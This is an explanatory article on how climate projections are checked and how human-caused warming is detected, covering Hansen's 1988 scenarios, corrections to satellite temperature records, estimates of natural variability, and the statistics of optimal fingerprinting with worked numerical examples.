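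A projection can fail because the model responds too strongly or weakly to a forcing, or because its makers assumed the wrong emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming (ΔT) by the change in human forcing (ΔF) and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from an extra 1.2 watts per square metre, an implied response of 1.85°C. If the forcing rises by only 0.8 watts and the world warms by 0.4°C, the implied response is again 1.85°C. The projection was 50 percent too warm only because the assumed emissions were too high. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

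The best-known case is the three projections that NASA's James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Scenario A assumed high emissions, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Hansen thought Scenario B was perhaps the most plausible. Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection against observations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no change.

| Hansen's 1988 scenario | Score for temperature | Score for implied response |
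|---|---|---|
| A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C (drastic cuts) | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B projected about 54 percent too much warming. Its forcing rose 27 percent faster than the real forcing, mostly because its assumed methane and halocarbon levels were too high. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced about a fifth too much warming for a given forcing. That excess is within the uncertainty of the comparison. Wrong assumptions about emissions therefore explain a little over half of the error.

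Hansen had published the forcings he assumed, and the adjustment lowered some scores, which counts against the objection that adjusting a failed projection afterwards will make almost anything look right. Manabe's 1970 projection dropped from 0.84 to 0.51. It had left out the heat that oceans absorb, which made the projected warming too large, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too small. The average score for all the projections was 0.69 before and after the adjustment, so some of the rise from 10 consistent projections to 14 may come from the uncertainty in past forcings, which makes it harder to show that a projection is wrong.

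The method of dividing warming by forcing gives a misleading answer for Scenario C, because its forcing stayed nearly constant after 2000 while its oceans were still warming. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, acknowledges this and adds that the real forcings are uncertain, mainly because of haze.

In the 1970s, scientists thought that the world had been cooling for several decades, so a forecast of warming could easily have done worse than a forecast of no change.

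### A prediction that seemed to fail

Manabe and Wetherald had specified a quantity (temperature), a place (two layers of the atmosphere) and a direction of change for each layer (warming in the lower, cooling in the upper). They gave no dates, because they compared climates that had fully adjusted to different amounts of carbon dioxide. Later projections, such as Hansen's, added dates. Critics need all four to show that a prediction has failed. If a prediction of warming has no date, its defenders can always say the warming is still to come. A forecast of "climate disruption" gives no direction, so either warming or cooling would fit it.

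For years, the prediction for the troposphere seemed to be failing. In November 1978, US weather satellites began to measure microwaves from oxygen molecules, which reveal the temperature of thick layers of air. Thermometers at the surface showed warming, but the early satellite data showed little in the troposphere. Since rising air links surface and tropospheric temperatures, the thermometers, the satellites or the theory had to be wrong. Some critics blamed the thermometers, but according to the 2019 review by Santer and colleagues, later work did not support this.

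Much of the dispute was about how to correct the satellite data. Satellites gradually lose height, which changes their view of the atmosphere. Their orbits also drift, so they pass over each place at a different time of day. If measurements shift from afternoon to evening, the change can look like cooling. The instruments' calibration drifts as well, and a new type of instrument came into use in 1998.

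Another problem was that one of the main satellite measurements of the troposphere also picks up some radiation from the stratosphere, which was cooling. If, for example, 90 percent of the reading comes from air warming by 0.20°C per decade and 10 percent from air cooling by 0.30°C per decade, the measured warming is only 0.15°C per decade, a quarter less than the real trend in the troposphere. Researchers now use separate measurements of the stratosphere to remove this effect.

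Changing data that disagree with a theory is risky, because people may stop looking for errors once they get the answer they expect. Corrections are more credible when researchers can work them out without knowing which temperature trend the theory predicts. For example, they can base corrections on a satellite's height and the time it passes overhead, and on comparisons between two satellites that operate at the same time. Three groups now process the data separately, and the expected warming of the troposphere stands out from natural variability in all three records.

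The models still do not match the satellite data exactly. The 2023 study by Santer and colleagues found that between 1986 and 2022 the models, on average, simulated more warming in the troposphere and more cooling in the stratosphere than the satellites measured. Part of the gap in the troposphere probably arose because slow natural swings in the Pacific happened at different times in the models and in reality, and allowing for this narrows the gap. Errors in the models' forcings, in their response to those forcings and in the satellite data may also contribute.

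Natural swings in the upper stratosphere are too small to explain the gap there. Santer and colleagues think errors in the forcings are a more plausible cause, partly because scientists substantially revised their estimates of past forcings between the last two generations of models and are still revising them.

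## Measuring natural variability, and how long a trend must last to stand out

A trend can match a prediction by coincidence. The troposphere warmed between 1979 and 2018, as predicted, but its temperature also drifts up or down for decades without any outside cause. To judge whether 40 years of warming is unusual, researchers need to know how large 40-year trends get without such a cause.

The thermometer record is a poor source for measuring slow natural variability. It covers much of the globe only from about 1850, which gives four separate 40-year periods, and greenhouse gases, haze or volcanoes affected all of them. The scatter from one year to the next is much easier to measure, but researchers can learn little from it about slow variation. Suppose temperature naturally swings 0.1°C above and below its average in a 60-year cycle. For 30 years of each cycle, it rises by 0.2°C, or almost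 0.007°C a year. Someone with a 20-year record from those 30 years could easily mistake the rise for a lasting trend.

### Three sources of noise estimates

Most detection studies estimate noise from control runs, in which a climate model simulates centuries of weather while greenhouse gases, sunlight and other outside influences stay at pre-industrial levels. All variation in such a run is internal variability. Li and Li (2026), in *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, used 29 control runs of roughly 100 to 1,200 years each. To test the warming from 1951 to 2020, they cut the runs into 70-year blocks, which gave them 181 examples of how temperature might change over that length of time on its own.

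Before cutting the runs, Li and Li removed a straight-line trend at each location, because a model that has not fully settled drifts slowly. This step can also remove some real slow variability. A bigger weakness is that control runs measure the model's variability, which may differ from the Earth's. A model that leaves out a process also leaves out the fluctuations that process causes.

Researchers can instead subtract their best estimate of the signal from observations, but this requires them to know the signal already. If their estimate is too small, some of the warming stays in the noise and makes detection harder. If they fit a very flexible curve, it absorbs natural swings too, and the noise looks too small. Santer and colleagues acknowledged in their 2019 study that nobody observes pure internal variability, so some uncertainty will always remain, especially for swings that last several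 decades.

Many researchers have treated such swings in the North Atlantic as internal, but *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) cites a 2020 argument by Michael Mann and colleagues that the swings mainly reflect a combination of natural and human forcing. If they are right, anyone who subtracts only a smooth greenhouse trend will count part of the forced change as noise.

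Tree rings, ice cores, lake sediments and other proxies extend the record to before industrial emissions. They are indirect, since a tree's growth depends on rainfall as well as temperature. Reconstructions based on them can disagree. *Volcano–climate interactions* compares two reconstructions of the summer of 1816, after Mount Tambora erupted. Both show severe cold in central Europe, but one shows a warm summer in eastern Europe and the other a cold one.

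Outside factors also influenced the pre-industrial climate. In the simulations used in *Forced changes in a Tibetan lake ecosystem over the past millennium*, volcanic cooling recurs throughout the last thousand years. The total variation in a proxy record therefore includes the effects of such factors as well as internal variability. Researchers can try to subtract the effect of eruptions, but then they again need to know a signal before they can measure the noise.

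### How long a trend must last

Suppose researchers fit a straight line to T yearly temperatures, and the noise in each year is independent of the other years, with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the trend, which is the typical size of the trend that noise alone would produce, is:

standard error = s / √(T(T² − 1)/12)

The quantity under the square root is the sum of each year's squared distance from the middle of the record. A longer record has more years, and its first and last years are further from the middle, so a random warm or cold year changes the slope less. Doubling the length of a long record divides the standard error by about 2.8.

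If the warming trend is 0.02°C a year and the noise is 0.1°C, the trend's standard error after 5 years is 0.032°C a year, which is larger than the trend itself. After 10 years the standard error is 0.0110°C a year, and the trend is 1.8 standard errors. After 11 years the standard error is 0.0095°C a year, and the trend is 2.1 standard errors, which passes the common threshold of 1.96. Noise alone would exceed that threshold, in one direction or the other, 5 percent of the time.

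Real temperatures are correlated from one year to the next, partly because the ocean stores heat. If the noise in consecutive years has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of about √((1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5)), or 1.73. The trend then takes 16 years to pass the threshold.

Researchers might not detect the trend even after 16 years. When the true trend is exactly 1.96 standard errors, noise pushes the measured trend below the threshold about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true trend has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The table gives the waiting times for noise of 0.1°C.

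| True trend (°C a year) | Correlation between successive years | Years until the trend passes 1.96 standard errors | Years for an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 25 | 31 |

The world warmed by about 0.01°C a year between 1951 and 2010. With noise like that in the table, the 15 years of slower warming from 1998 to 2012 were too short a period to show reliably whether a trend of that size had stopped.

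A single correlation between successive years cannot describe a cycle that lasts 60 years, so climate researchers often skip the formula. To test a 30-year trend, they calculate many 30-year trends from control runs and measure how much they vary.

### Early estimates of when warming would show

The 1979 Charney report predicted that the oceans would delay the detection of warming by absorbing heat. As Santer and colleagues recount, it cautioned that people might have no warning until a considerable change in climate had become inevitable.

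A year later Roland Madden and Veerabhadran Ramanathan, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, estimated when the warming should become detectable. They measured how much temperatures at 60 degrees north varied from year to year and compared this with the warming that climate models predicted for that latitude. The comparison implied that the warming should already have been detectable, but it was not. They suggested that the oceans were delaying it by more than a decade, or that something else was cooling the region. Allowing for these delays and for errors in the models, they thought detection might take until 2000. They also advised researchers to look at several variables at once, since an unnoticed cooling influence could hide the warming in any one of them.

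The IPCC was similarly cautious in 1990, when it thought that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. Li and Li revisited this judgement with modern data and models, testing global temperature from 1951 up to the year of each IPCC report. With the record that ended at the first report, their new statistical method detected a human influence, but a commonly used older method did not. From the second report onwards, both methods detected it. The human signal was therefore near the limit of detection around 1990, and whether it was detected depended on how researchers handled the noise. Li and Li point out that the IPCC had neither these simulations nor these methods at the time.

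### When warming stood out in the satellite record

In 2019 Santer and colleagues asked when the human signal had emerged in satellite measurements of the troposphere, which began in 1979. Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), NOAA's satellite research centre (STAR) and the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) supplied the records.

They averaged simulations from 37 models to find the expected pattern of warming across 576 areas of the globe. For each year of observations, they multiplied the temperature departure in each area by the pattern's value there, then added up the results to measure how strongly the pattern appeared that year. If the world was warming as expected, this sum should rise over time.

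To estimate the noise, they took the last 200 years from each of 36 control runs, so that models with longer runs would not dominate. They put all 7,200 years, in which the pattern could appear only by chance, through the same calculation. They then fitted a trend to the first few years of satellite data, divided it by the standard deviation of control-run trends of the same length, and repeated this as the record grew. They counted the signal as detected once the ratio passed a threshold and stayed above it for every longer record.

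| Satellite record | Year the ratio passed 3 | Year the ratio passed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 1998 | 2003 |
| RSS | 1998 | 2005 |
| UAH | 2002 | 2016 |

All three records had thus passed three standard deviations, or three sigma, by 2002. Two passed five sigma by 2005, and the third, UAH, did so by 2016. The UAH result is useful because even the group whose data have consistently shown the least warming reached five sigma, although its lower trend delayed detection by more than a decade.

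These dates are retrospective. A researcher in 1998 could have seen the ratio pass 3, but could not have known that it would stay above it. The researcher would also have lacked the later corrections to the satellite data and the models that supplied the pattern and the noise.

### What five sigma means

Particle physicists conventionally require five sigma before they announce a discovery, as they did with the Higgs boson. In the satellite study, five sigma means the observed trend in the pattern's strength was five times the standard deviation of natural trends of the same length. If natural trends follow a bell curve, about one in 3.5 million would be that large in the expected direction, compared with one in 741 at three sigma.

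The calculation assumes that only internal variability is at work and estimates how often it would produce such a strong match. It does not give the probability that this assumption is true. Some press reports misread the result as a chance of one in a million or less that something other than human activity was causing the warming.

These two probabilities can be very different. If researchers test 1,000 quantities at three sigma and detect the only one that is really changing, they should also expect about 1.3 false alarms, because each of the other 999 has a one in 741 chance of producing one. On average, more than half of their detections would then be false. The satellite result is much more trustworthy than a detection from a blind search like this, because scientists had strong physical reasons to expect the troposphere to warm. But that trust comes partly from the physics, which the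 sigma value does not include.

The control runs also leave out changes in the sun and volcanoes, so Santer and colleagues needed other evidence to rule out those causes. Human forcing was much larger than natural forcing over those 40 years, and the detection dates barely changed when they took the expected pattern from simulations with human influences alone.

The one-in-3.5-million figure is also an extrapolation. The 7,200 years of control runs contain only 180 separate 40-year periods, and researchers would need about 140 million years of simulation to see an event that rare about once. Instead, they assume that natural trends follow a bell curve and that the models produce the right amount of natural variability. If real natural trends were twice as large as the simulated ones, five sigma would become 2.5 sigma, or about one in 160.

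Santer and colleagues describe as critical their assumption that models simulate natural variability adequately. Earlier comparisons had found that models slightly overestimate how much tropospheric temperature varies over 5 to 20 years. The team could not rule out that models underestimate variability over 30 to 40 years, which is harder to check against observations. But models would have to underestimate it by a factor of two or more to overturn detection at three sigma.

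### Where a signal stands out first

The year of detection depends on what researchers measure as well as on how fast the climate is changing. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (2025), Santer, Solomon and colleagues asked when human influence would have become detectable if accurate temperature measurements of the whole atmosphere had begun in 1860. In simulations from nine climate models, human-caused cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere stood out by about 1885. With measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone, it stood out by 1894.

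Carbon dioxide had hardly begun to rise by then. Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* puts the increase between 1860 and 1899 at only 10 ppm, compared with about 54 ppm between 2000 and 2024. The signal was still detectable because carbon dioxide strongly cools the upper stratosphere, where natural temperature variations are small and differ in pattern from the human signal. Warming of the troposphere did not stand out until the second half of the twentieth century, partly because natural variations there look more like the human signal.

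In *Counterfactual history*, the historian of science James Fleming (2025) objects to the exercise, calling such scenarios "merely entertaining" and pointing out that nineteenth-century scientists lacked detailed measurements and a good understanding of radiant heat. This is a fair warning against blaming them for missing the signal. But Santer and colleagues asked how large the signal was compared with the noise, and the answer does not depend on what anyone knew in 1885. Their result is limited instead by the lack of stratospheric measurements from that time, which meant they had to take both the signal and the noise from models. When they compared the models with modern observations, they found no error large enough to change their conclusion.

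Guan, Santer and colleagues applied the same idea to ozone in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026). They ran one model 16 times with identical forcings and slightly different starting conditions. They took the average of the runs as the signal and the differences between runs as the noise. If modern satellites had measured ozone from 1950, scientists could have detected human-caused ozone loss in the tropical upper stratosphere by 1957, nearly 30 years before they reported the Antarctic ozone hole. The early loss came mainly from carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent.

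Measuring the total ozone overhead would not have revealed the loss nearly so soon. At every latitude, its natural variation between 1950 and 1960 was at least twice as large as the loss. The loss in the upper stratosphere was small but much larger than the natural variation there, so the global 15-year trend had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11.

### When the simulated noise is wrong

When a model simulates too much noise, the test for a trend becomes too strict, and researchers detect real changes late or miss them. Suppose the climate warms by 0.02°C a year and the true noise is 0.1°C, independent from year to year. If a model simulates twice that noise, researchers will wait 17 years instead of 11 before the trend passes 1.96 standard errors.

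If the model simulates only half the real noise, the trend passes the threshold after 7 years. Researchers would detect this real trend sooner, but they would also report many trends that do not exist. They would think their false alarm rate was 5 percent when it was about 33 percent.

Studies published in 2026 found that climate models overstate natural variability in some cases and understate it in others. For surface temperature, they mostly overstate it. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2026) estimates that simulations overstate variability by a factor of about 1.75 in central North America, but that the factor is close to one in the west of the continent. Correcting for the excess made the study's estimates of the human contribution more precise. The results suggest that standard tests, which assume that simulated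 and observed variability are equal, are often stricter than they need to be. But the study used one correction factor for each region, and this fitted poorly over areas as large as Eurasia, probably because the error varies from place to place.

The models simulate too little variability in the water stored on land. *The Missing Counterfactual for Terrestrial Water Storage Attribution* compared simulations from two models with 23 years of satellite gravity measurements, which show how much water each river basin holds. If the simulated variability were realistic, the observed size of the swings in water storage should fall within the simulated range in about 90 percent of the 184 basins. It did so in 47 percent for the first model and 37 percent for the second. For the depth of severe droughts, the figures were 25 percent for the first model and 39 percent for the second.

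A researcher who trusted these simulations could mistake an ordinary drought for evidence of human influence. Running the same models more times would not help, because every run has the same faults, such as groundwater that is too shallow or soil that drains too quickly. According to the study, models need to represent these processes better before anyone uses the simulations to identify the causes of changes in water storage.

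Models may also vary too much on some timescales and too little on others. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* notes that they have difficulty producing multidecadal internal swings in the Atlantic as large as those observed. *Multidecadal forcing of European windstorm losses in CMIP6-DAMIP models* (2025) reports a similar shortfall for European windstorm losses, which peaked in the 1980s and 1990s. The simulated peak, produced by internal variability and human-made haze together, was typically only 25 to 65 percent as large as the observed one.

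The effect on detection depends on what caused the swings. If they are internal, the models simulate too little noise over several decades, and tests on trends of that length detect a signal too easily. If Mann and colleagues are right that forcing caused most of the Atlantic swings, the simulated noise there may be about right, and the error would be in the forcings or in how the models respond to them.

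## Combining many measurements: the optimal fingerprint

Temperature records cover thousands of places, and both the expected warming and the natural variability differ from place to place. When climate modellers in the 1970s changed something in a model, such as the amount of carbon dioxide, they usually tested for a significant response at each grid point separately. A grid point is a location where the model calculates the weather.

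Like any blind search, testing every grid point produces false alarms, on average about 50 per 1,000 points at a 5 percent threshold. Neighbouring points tend to be warm or cold together, so the false alarms cluster, and one test might produce 10 and the next 150. That makes it hard to judge how many detections are too many to be chance.

Testing each place separately also wastes information. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5 at each of 100 places, which is too low to detect the signal reliably at any of them. If the noise is independent between places, the average of all 100 has a ratio of 5. But if the noise at every pair of places has a correlation of 0.2, the ratio for the average is only 1.1, because averaging does not cancel shared fluctuations. Researchers therefore need to know how large the noise is at each place and how it is correlated between places.

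Klaus Hasselmann addressed both problems in 1979. As Santer and colleagues recount, he argued that researchers should treat signal and noise as "multi-dimensional vector quantities" and test the whole field at once. A vector is a list of numbers, in this case the change at each place. With two places, researchers can draw it as an arrow on graph paper. The arrow's direction shows how the changes at the two places compare, and its length shows how large the change is overall. With 1,000 places, the arrow has 1,000 dimensions and nobody can draw it, but the arithmetic is the same.

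Hasselmann's 1979 paper was hard to read, according to *From Decoding Turbulence to Unveiling the Fingerprint of Climate Change* (von Storch 2022), a book about him by a former colleague. In 1993 Hasselmann published a much clearer version that also covered changes over time.

### Why researchers need to know the direction in advance

Suppose researchers measure 100 quantities, scaled so that the noise in each is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. The signal across all 100 is a vector of length 3. If the researchers know which way it should point, they can measure only how far the observations extend in that direction. The signal contributes 3 to this measurement and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the result exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 about 85 percent of the time.

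If they do not know the signal's direction, they can only check whether the whole arrow is unusually long. Noise alone gives it a squared length of about 100, give or take 14, and the signal adds only 9. The chance of detection falls to about 16 percent. With 10 quantities instead of 100, it would be about 50 percent, because each extra quantity adds noise whether or not it contains any signal.

Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, called this a "needle in a haystack" situation. He thought climate researchers could normally avoid it, because models predict the direction of the signal, or at least narrow it down to a few possibilities.

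Researchers have to predict the direction of change before they see the data. If they choose it afterward, they can pick whichever direction the data happen to point in. With 100 quantities, pure noise has a length of about 10 standard deviations in that direction, so they would report a ten-sigma discovery when nothing had changed.

Physicists searching for gravitational waves had a similar advantage, as Bjorn Stevens points out in the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021*. They could detect an extremely weak signal from two merging black holes because they had already calculated what it should look like.

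### Which measurements should count most

Researchers who know the expected pattern still have to decide how much weight to give each measurement. Suppose a model predicts warming of 2°C in one region and 1°C in another. The noise has a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2°C) in the first region and 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5°C) in the second. For now, assume the noise in the two regions is independent.

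The researchers multiply the change in each region by a weight and add the results. With weights of 2 and 1, the expected signal is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The noise variance is 2² × 4 + 1² × 0.25 = 16.25, which gives a standard deviation of 4.03 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.24.

| What the weights are based on | Weights | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Chance of passing 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
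| First region alone | 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 17% |
| Predicted signal | 2, 1 | 5 | 4.03 | 1.24 | 24% |
| Second region alone | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 52% |
| Predicted signal divided by noise variance | 0.5, 4 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 61% |

In this example, the best weights use both regions and give the quieter one eight times as much weight as the other. Many early studies gave the most weight to the region where the model predicted the most warming. Doing that here works worse than ignoring that region, because its noise swamps the measurement from the quieter one, though ignoring it loses some information.

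To find these weights, consider what happens when the researchers slightly increase the weight on one region. The signal grows in proportion to the predicted warming there. The noise variance grows in proportion to the region's current weight times its own variance. If the second amount divided by the first is higher in one region than in the other, the researchers can get the same signal with less noise by moving some weight to the other region. They can stop when it is equal everywhere:

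weight × noise variance / predicted signal = the same number for every region

Weights of 2 and 1 give 2 × 4 / 2 = 4 for the first region and 1 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 for the second, so the first region has far too much weight. Weights of 0.5 and 4 give 1 for both. The best weight for each region is therefore its predicted signal divided by its noise variance. Multiplying all the weights by the same number makes no difference, because the signal and the noise change by the same factor.

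Hasselmann derived the general rule for any number of measurements, including ones whose noise is correlated. Call the list of predicted changes g, the list of weights f, and the covariance matrix of the noise C. This matrix is a table with each measurement's noise variance on the diagonal and, elsewhere, a number for each pair of measurements that shows how strongly they vary together. The signal-to-noise ratio is:

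ratio = fᵀg / √(fᵀCf)

Here fᵀg means multiplying each weight by the matching predicted change and adding up the results, and fᵀCf is the variance of the noise in the weighted sum. To maximise the ratio, Hasselmann held the signal constant and minimised the noise, as in the two-region example. The noise is smallest when Cf is proportional to g, which gives:

f = C⁻¹g

Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is the matrix equivalent of dividing by the variance, so it gives less weight to noisier measurements. The highest possible ratio is √(gᵀC⁻¹g), which in the example is √(2²/4 + 1²/0.25), or √5.

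The inverse also adjusts for shared noise. If the noise in the two regions has a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are now in the proportion −1 to 5.5, and the ratio rises to 2.71. The first region has a negative weight, even though the model predicts that it will warm, because it now serves mainly to measure the shared noise. If it is much warmer than expected, natural variability has probably warmed the second region too, and the negative weight subtracts some of that warming.

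Hasselmann called the list of weights the "optimal fingerprint", but most researchers now use "fingerprint" for the predicted pattern.

### From places to patterns and years

The noise in real temperatures has large patterns, such as El Niño. Statisticians can split it into patterns that vary independently of each other, called empirical orthogonal functions. Hasselmann showed that the simple rule applies again if researchers describe the climate by the strength of each of these patterns. The best weight for each pattern is then its share of the signal divided by its variance, which reduces the influence of the patterns that naturally vary the most.

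The same rule applies to years. To detect a steady trend, researchers usually fit a straight line. Hasselmann found that this is the best method only if the noise is independent from year to year. If the noise includes slow swings, the first and last years should get more weight than a straight-line fit gives them. In one of his examples, with 100 time steps and strong slow variations, the best weights gave a signal-to-noise ratio about 1.9 times that of a straight-line fit.

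Before Hasselmann's method, researchers often looked for the single most sensitive measure of climate change, such as global temperature, sea ice or sea level. His method can combine all of them, including records of different lengths from unevenly spaced stations, provided researchers know how the noise in them varies.

Two other approaches led to the same answer. In 1982 Thomas Bell calculated which weighted average of temperatures would show warming earliest, and in 1995 Gerald North and colleagues designed a filter to let the signal through while blocking as much noise as possible. *Comparison of Statistically Optimal Approaches to Detecting Anthropogenic Climate Change* (Hegerl and North, 1997) showed that all three methods share the same core, and compared them to the way engineers find a known signal in noisy radio or radar data.

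### Scaling factors

The weights tell researchers whether a pattern is present, but they also want to know how strong it is. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, treated the method as a form of linear regression, the standard technique for estimating how much one quantity changes with another. For a single cause, the equation is:

observations = scaling factor × predicted pattern + noise

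The scaling factor is the number by which researchers must multiply the model's predicted pattern to match the observations best. If it is 1, the model predicted the right amount of change. If it is 0.5, the observed response is half as large as predicted, and if it is 0, the pattern is absent. With y for the observations, the best estimate is:

scaling factor = gᵀC⁻¹y / gᵀC⁻¹g

The numerator is Hasselmann's weighted sum of the observations, and the denominator is the same weighted sum of the model's predictions. If the covariance matrix is correct, the standard error is 1/√(gᵀC⁻¹g).

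Suppose the first region in the two-region example with independent noise cools by 1°C and the second warms by 1.5°C. The weighted sum of these observations is 0.5 × (−1) + 4 × 1.5 = 5.5. The weighted sum of the model's predictions is 5, so the scaling factor is 5.5/5 = 1.1. Its standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.0. The interval excludes zero, so the researchers have detected the pattern, even though the first region cooled when the model predicted warming. That region is so noisy that a fall of 1°C is weak evidence against the prediction. If the researchers had weighted the regions by the predicted signal alone, they would have estimated a scaling factor of −0.1 and failed to detect the pattern.

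Researchers can also include several patterns in the regression, each with its own scaling factor, to separate the effects of different causes. The IPCC's *Methods Used to Detect Externally Forced Signals* (2007) explains that scaling factors allow for errors in how strongly the model responds to a forcing and in how much of that forcing researchers gave it. In both cases, the scaling factor corrects the size of the pattern but not its shape.

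### A wrong pattern and wrong noise

Hegerl and North point out that researchers may miss a real change if the predicted pattern is wrong, because the weights are no longer the best ones. But a wrong pattern doesn't make them more likely to detect a change that isn't there, because they still compare the weighted sum with the noise in that same sum. If the model in the two-region example had predicted 1°C and 2°C instead of 2°C and 1°C, the signal-to-noise ratio would have fallen only from 2.24 to 2.11. If only the overall size of the pattern is wrong, detection is unaffected. Both kinds of error matter much more when researchers try to identify the cause.

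Errors in the noise estimate can be worse. Suppose the variance in the second region is really 1, but the model gives 0.25. Researchers who use the weights 0.5 and 4 think their false alarm rate is 5 percent, but it is about 29 percent. With the weights 2 and 1, the same error would raise it only to about 5.5 percent. The optimal weights are more vulnerable because they rely most on regions where the model shows little noise, and it may show little noise only because it simulates the region badly.

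Allen and Tett warned that any climate model is likely to have too little variability at small scales, and that optimisation may automatically give such unrealistic features a high weight. They recommended using only aspects of the climate where nobody can show that the model's variability is inadequate, and proposed a test to identify them.

### Too few simulations

Even if a model simulated natural variability perfectly, researchers would need many simulations to estimate the covariance matrix. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Fingerprinting in Detection and Attribution of Climate Change*, give the example of ten-year average temperatures over 110 years in 25 areas of the globe. That makes 275 measurements, so the matrix is 275 by 275 and has 37,950 different numbers to estimate, typically from a few hundred simulated samples at most.

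With fewer samples than measurements, the matrix has no inverse. For example, suppose researchers have only one sample of the noise in the two regions. In it, the first region is 2°C warmer than normal and the second is 0.5°C warmer. The first region's departure from normal minus four times the second's is then zero. That combination seems to have no noise, so any signal in it would have an infinite signal-to-noise ratio. With the true variances, the ratio is only 0.7.

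*Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2025) used 696 measurements and 181 samples from control runs. At least 515 independent combinations of the measurements would therefore seem to have no noise. Having slightly more samples than measurements would make the matrix invertible, but the combinations with the least noise would still seem to have less than they do.

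The older solution is truncation. Researchers keep only the strongest patterns of natural variability, which they can estimate fairly well, and discard the rest. Hegerl and North describe an analysis of 30-year trends that kept ten dimensions. A 1,000-year control run had supplied fewer than 33 independent samples, and the researchers chose ten as a compromise because fewer dimensions would have left little room to improve the weights and more would have meant relying on poorly measured noise. Truncation can also remove part of the signal, since the strongest patterns of natural variability are not necessarily the patterns in which the climate warms.

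A newer solution, shrinkage, keeps all the measurements but adjusts the matrix. The French climate scientist Aurélien Ribes and colleagues introduced it to the field in 2009, using a method that the statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf had published in 2004. In its simplest form, researchers add the same small number, λ, to every variance on the diagonal:

adjusted matrix = sample covariance matrix + λ × identity matrix

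The identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After the adjustment, no combination of measurements seems to be free of noise, so the adjusted matrix has an inverse.

In the single-sample example, setting λ to 0.5 gives weights in the proportion 1 to 5. Their true signal-to-noise ratio is 2.19, close to the best possible 2.24. Setting λ to either 0.2 or 1 lowers the ratio to 1.79. As λ becomes very large, differences in noise between regions stop affecting the weights, and the ratio falls to 1.24, the same as from weighting by the predicted signal.

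Ribes and colleagues chose the amount of shrinkage that should bring the adjusted matrix as close as possible to the true one. Li and Li instead chose the amount that makes the scaling factors most precise, because researchers want to know those factors. In earlier tests, Ribes and colleagues had found shrinkage more accurate than truncation, mainly because truncation's results depend heavily on how many patterns researchers keep.

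Neither solution fully recovers Hasselmann's optimal weights, because calculating them requires the true covariance matrix. Li and colleagues therefore drop the word "optimal" and call the method "regularized fingerprinting". Uncertainty in the matrix also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow.

Researchers can avoid a related error by choosing the weights with one set of simulations and testing the result with another. If they use the same set for both, the weights will favour whatever happened to vary little in those simulations, and the test will underestimate how much it normally varies. Hegerl and North warn that this can lead to false detections. With separate sets, poorly chosen weights only make a real signal harder to detect, unless all the simulations have the same fault.

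### Noise in the predicted pattern

The predicted pattern also contains noise, because a climate model produces its own El Niños and other fluctuations along with the response to a forcing. Researchers reduce this noise by averaging n simulations with the same forcing, which lowers its variance to 1/n of that in a single simulation.

Ordinary regression assumes that the predicted pattern is exact. If the pattern contains noise, the estimated scaling factor is too close to zero. Suppose there are 275 measurements and the signal-to-noise ratio with the best weights is 10, so that gᵀC⁻¹g is 100. With n simulations, their noise adds about 275/n to this number, which is the denominator in the formula for the scaling factor. With 5 simulations, the denominator grows from 100 to 155, and the estimate is only about 65 percent of the true value. With 50 simulations, it is about 95 percent. The problem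 is therefore greatest for weak signals and for causes that modellers have simulated only a few times.

In 2003 Myles Allen and Peter Stott proposed a solution called total least squares, which allows for errors in the pattern as well as in the observations. For one pattern, x, averaged over n simulations, researchers choose the scaling factor a that minimises:

(y − ax)ᵀC⁻¹(y − ax) / (1 + a²/n)

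The numerator measures the mismatch between the observations and the scaled pattern, with less weight where the noise is large. The denominator accounts for the mismatch expected from noise. The observations contribute 1 and the pattern contributes a²/n, because scaling the pattern also scales its noise. As n grows, a²/n shrinks toward zero and the method approaches ordinary regression with Hasselmann's weights. Total least squares relies on the assumption that natural variability has the same covariance matrix in the model as in the real climate.

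### The test on global temperatures

Hegerl, von Storch and colleagues (1996) tested Hasselmann's method on real surface temperatures in *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method*. They examined how temperature trends over periods of 15 to 30 years varied across the globe. They took the expected pattern from a simulation of rising greenhouse gases in a model of the atmosphere and ocean, reduced it to a small number of dimensions, and gave more weight to the dimensions with less noise.

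They estimated the noise both from long control runs and from the observations minus their estimate of greenhouse warming. Unlike the control runs, the observations included the effects of volcanoes and changes in the sun.

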